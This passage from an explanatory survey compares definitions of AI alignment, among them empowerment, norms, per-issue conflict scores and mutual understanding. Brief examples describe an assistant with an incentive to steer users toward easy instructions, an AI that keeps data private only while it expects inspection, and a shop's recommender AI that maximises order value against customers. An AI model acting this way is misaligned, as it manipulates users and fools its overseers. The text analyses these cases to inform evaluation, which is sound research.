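When more than one person is involved, the AI also needs to know whom to empower. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises earlier work for ignoring this question, people's limited rationality, and whether people can achieve their goals. It proposes an objective that fairly combines different people's power, meaning their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want.

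Measuring empowerment doesn't require a person's utility function, so this definition avoids much of the attribution problem for people. It does the same for the AI only if we care about what the AI does rather than what it aims at. Like Kosoy's formula for games, a measure of effects can give a high score to an agent with other motives, such as a burglar who unlocks every door in a building.

### The case against matching preferences

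Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that we shouldn't try to match an AI's preferences to a person's in the first place. Their argument against utility functions as descriptions of people has three main premises:

1. People make systematic errors, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities, so they are not just utility maximisers who sometimes slip at random.
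2. Some of people's preferences are incomplete, because the values involved have no common measure, so no utility function can represent them exactly.
3. People form preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty and health. A utility function leaves out these reasons, so it may not show how a person would judge a new kind of option.

They conclude that utility functions at best approximate people's preferences, and that preferences are only evidence of what people value.

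The first premise is the easiest for supporters of utility functions to accept, since they can treat errors as part of the planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the possible errors by assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and computing power. This might exclude strange planners, but it is itself an assumption about rationality.

The second premise is harder to accommodate. Someone may be unable to compare staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, with moving to a rich country that has no political freedom. Julia Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

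The paper's second argument is that rational agents don't need utility functions:

1. The usual reason for thinking that they do is that anyone could exploit an agent without one.
2. An agent that can't compare some options can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.
3. For many utility functions, no feasible computation finds the best action, so trying to maximise utility may be a poor use of limited resources.
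4. Expected utility theory explains how to pursue preferences, but not which preferences are worth having.

Suppose the emigrant in our example has a job in the democracy. She could trade it for a job in the rich country, then trade that for her old job at a lower salary, and end up worse off. If she follows the rule in the second premise, she will refuse the last trade because she has already given up the same job at a higher salary. This answers the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to guaranteed losses. It shows that a capable AI need not have a utility function, though a particular AI may still have one.

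An AI without complete preferences might even be safer. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 for following an easy instruction and 0.5 for following a hard one, and maximises its total reward over its lifetime. It has an incentive to persuade its user to give easy instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the AI should have complete preferences about how to carry out any series of instructions, but no preferences between different series. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

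### Standards that people agree on

People's preferences change, sometimes because of addiction or oppression, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that we need some further standard to decide which preferences an AI should serve. They propose that an AI is aligned if it meets the standards appropriate to its role. A good assistant, for instance, admits uncertainty about what someone wants, helps them with hard choices without deciding for them, lets their values develop without manipulation, and refuses to harm others. They think developers already do something similar by asking people to rate responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, because the raters judge whether a response meets a standard, not how much they would like it.

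Different roles in the same workplace may require different standards. In Li's example, nurses may focus on overall care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. An AI trained on their combined preferences could serve neither role well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI to negotiate its standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Counting preferences alone would favour letting the AI write them, but a fair agreement might give copyright holders a veto. People with very different values can accept such rules for different reasons, without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

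People may still fail to agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI could follow rules that people would hypothetically accept, and that disagreement does little damage when each group's AI hardly affects anyone else. But we need to know what people value to work out what they would accept, so the first reply brings back part of the problem of inference. The second doesn't help when one group's AI can seriously harm another, which is when agreement matters most. Li adds that the quality of negotiated standards may depend on whether a society has institutions that let people take part.

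### Checking that an agent follows a norm

We can test whether an AI follows some norms without knowing its motives. Suppose an AI must never send a patient's records outside the hospital. A single message can prove that it broke the rule. If it passes all of 3,000 independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would break the rule less than once in 1,000 cases drawn from the same range of situations. By contrast, several utility functions may fit an AI's behaviour no matter how much of it we observe.

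Other norms are harder to test because they refer to beliefs or intentions. An AI that tells a patient something false has lied only if it believed otherwise. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, judging whether an action was helpful involves estimating what the other person was trying to achieve. Checking whether an AI is honest and helpful therefore requires solving part of the attribution problem for both the AI and the people it serves.

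Even perfect compliance doesn't show that an agent is following the norm. An AI that keeps records private because it values privacy behaves the same as one that does so only because it expects an inspection, as long as the second AI keeps expecting one. To tell them apart, we need tests that the AI doesn't recognise as tests, or evidence from inside the system.

Results may also depend on how we test. Li describes a 2025 study in which Khan and colleagues found that survey methods for measuring language models' cultural values were unreliable. Small changes in method could affect the results, and values measured on some questions didn't reliably extend to others. As with fitted utilities, we should therefore test an AI on the work it will do.

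### Conflict on particular issues

Two agents may want the same thing in one area and opposite things in another. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, therefore measure misalignment separately for each problem area, such as buying food. Each agent has at most one goal per area, and each pair of goals has a probability c of being incompatible. The misalignment of a population in that area is the average, over all pairs of agents, of

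c × √(w₁ × w₂)

where w₁ and w₂, between 0 and 1, are how important the area is to each agent. Overall misalignment is the average across areas.

In their example, a customer uses a shop's app, whose AI recommends products. For food, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the shop wants profit, and the AI tries to maximise the value of each order. For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the shop wants to sell its stock, and the AI still tries to maximise the value of each order. The weights for the customer, shop and AI are 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for food, and 0.6, 0.7 and 1 for household goods.

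| Pair | Food: c | Food: weighted conflict | Household: c | Household: weighted conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Customer and AI | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Shop and AI | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.09 | | 0.42 |

The overall score is 0.26, but the scores for each area are more useful because they show that the customer can trust the AI's recommendations more for groceries than for late-night bargains. To use the method, we also have to specify whom an AI is aligned with. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, points out that propagandists who benefit from Facebook's AI may consider it aligned with them.

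Averaging can hide the most important conflict. In another example, Kierans and colleagues compare a self-driving car with a pedestrian in eight areas, including collisions, red lights and speed. If the car's and the pedestrian's goals conflict completely in every area, the weighted score is 0.70 for hitting the pedestrian but only 0.21 for the pair overall, because the pedestrian cares little about the other areas.

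The model replaces utility functions with goals, probabilities of conflict and weights, all of which somebody has to supply. The weights also represent how much each agent cares about an issue relative to other agents, which their preferences alone don't determine. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that how to learn an agent's goals remains an open question.

### Agents that understand each other

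Gordon Worley's first two formal statements of alignment compared agents' preferences over a shared set of options. He came to think that agents never share such a set, because each interprets the world in its own way. His third replaces options with thoughts, the contents of conscious experience, and compares preferences over them in the same way. In the fourth, agents A and H have different thoughts, so A relies on its model of H. Whenever that model implies that H finds y at least as good as x, A must as well.

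Worley saw that A could satisfy this trivially with a very crude model of H, and that H would have no way to check. His fifth statement therefore also requires H to find y at least as good as x whenever H's model of A implies that A does. He summarises the result as requiring A to learn H's values, and H to know enough about A to believe that A shares them.

This idea is attractive because we want to be able to recognise an aligned AI as well as have one. But the formal statement doesn't require either model to be accurate. Suppose H wants tea, but A believes that H wants coffee and so prefers to serve coffee. H wrongly believes that A prefers to serve tea. A's preference matches its model of H, and H's preference matches H's model of A, so both conditions hold even though H gets coffee.

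Worley also assumes that any AI with general intelligence will be conscious, and that each of its thoughts will have some value to it. If an AI has no experiences, his last three statements don't apply to it, however well it behaves. We could avoid this assumption by comparing states in each agent's model of the world instead of thoughts, and requiring the models to be accurate. Li describes a similar proposal by Shen and colleagues, called bidirectional alignment, in which developers adapt AI to people and also help people understand and correct AI. Even without the assumption about consciousness, we would need to know what each agent prefers and what it believes about the other's preferences.

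### What each definition requires us to know

| Definition | About the AI | About people |
|---|---|---|
| Similar utility functions | Its utility function | Their utility functions |
| Intent | Whether it is trying to do what the person wants | What "wants" means when their wishes conflict or change |
| Assistance | Whether it aims at the person's reward, and how it learns | How their wants lead to actions |
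| Empowerment | How it affects what they can do | What they do, and which outcomes count as different |
| Norms | What it does and, for norms such as honesty, what it believes or intends | Which standards they accept or would accept |
| Conflict by issue | Its goal in each area and how important the area is to it | The same |
| Mutual understanding | Its preferences and its model of the person | Their preferences and their model of the AI |
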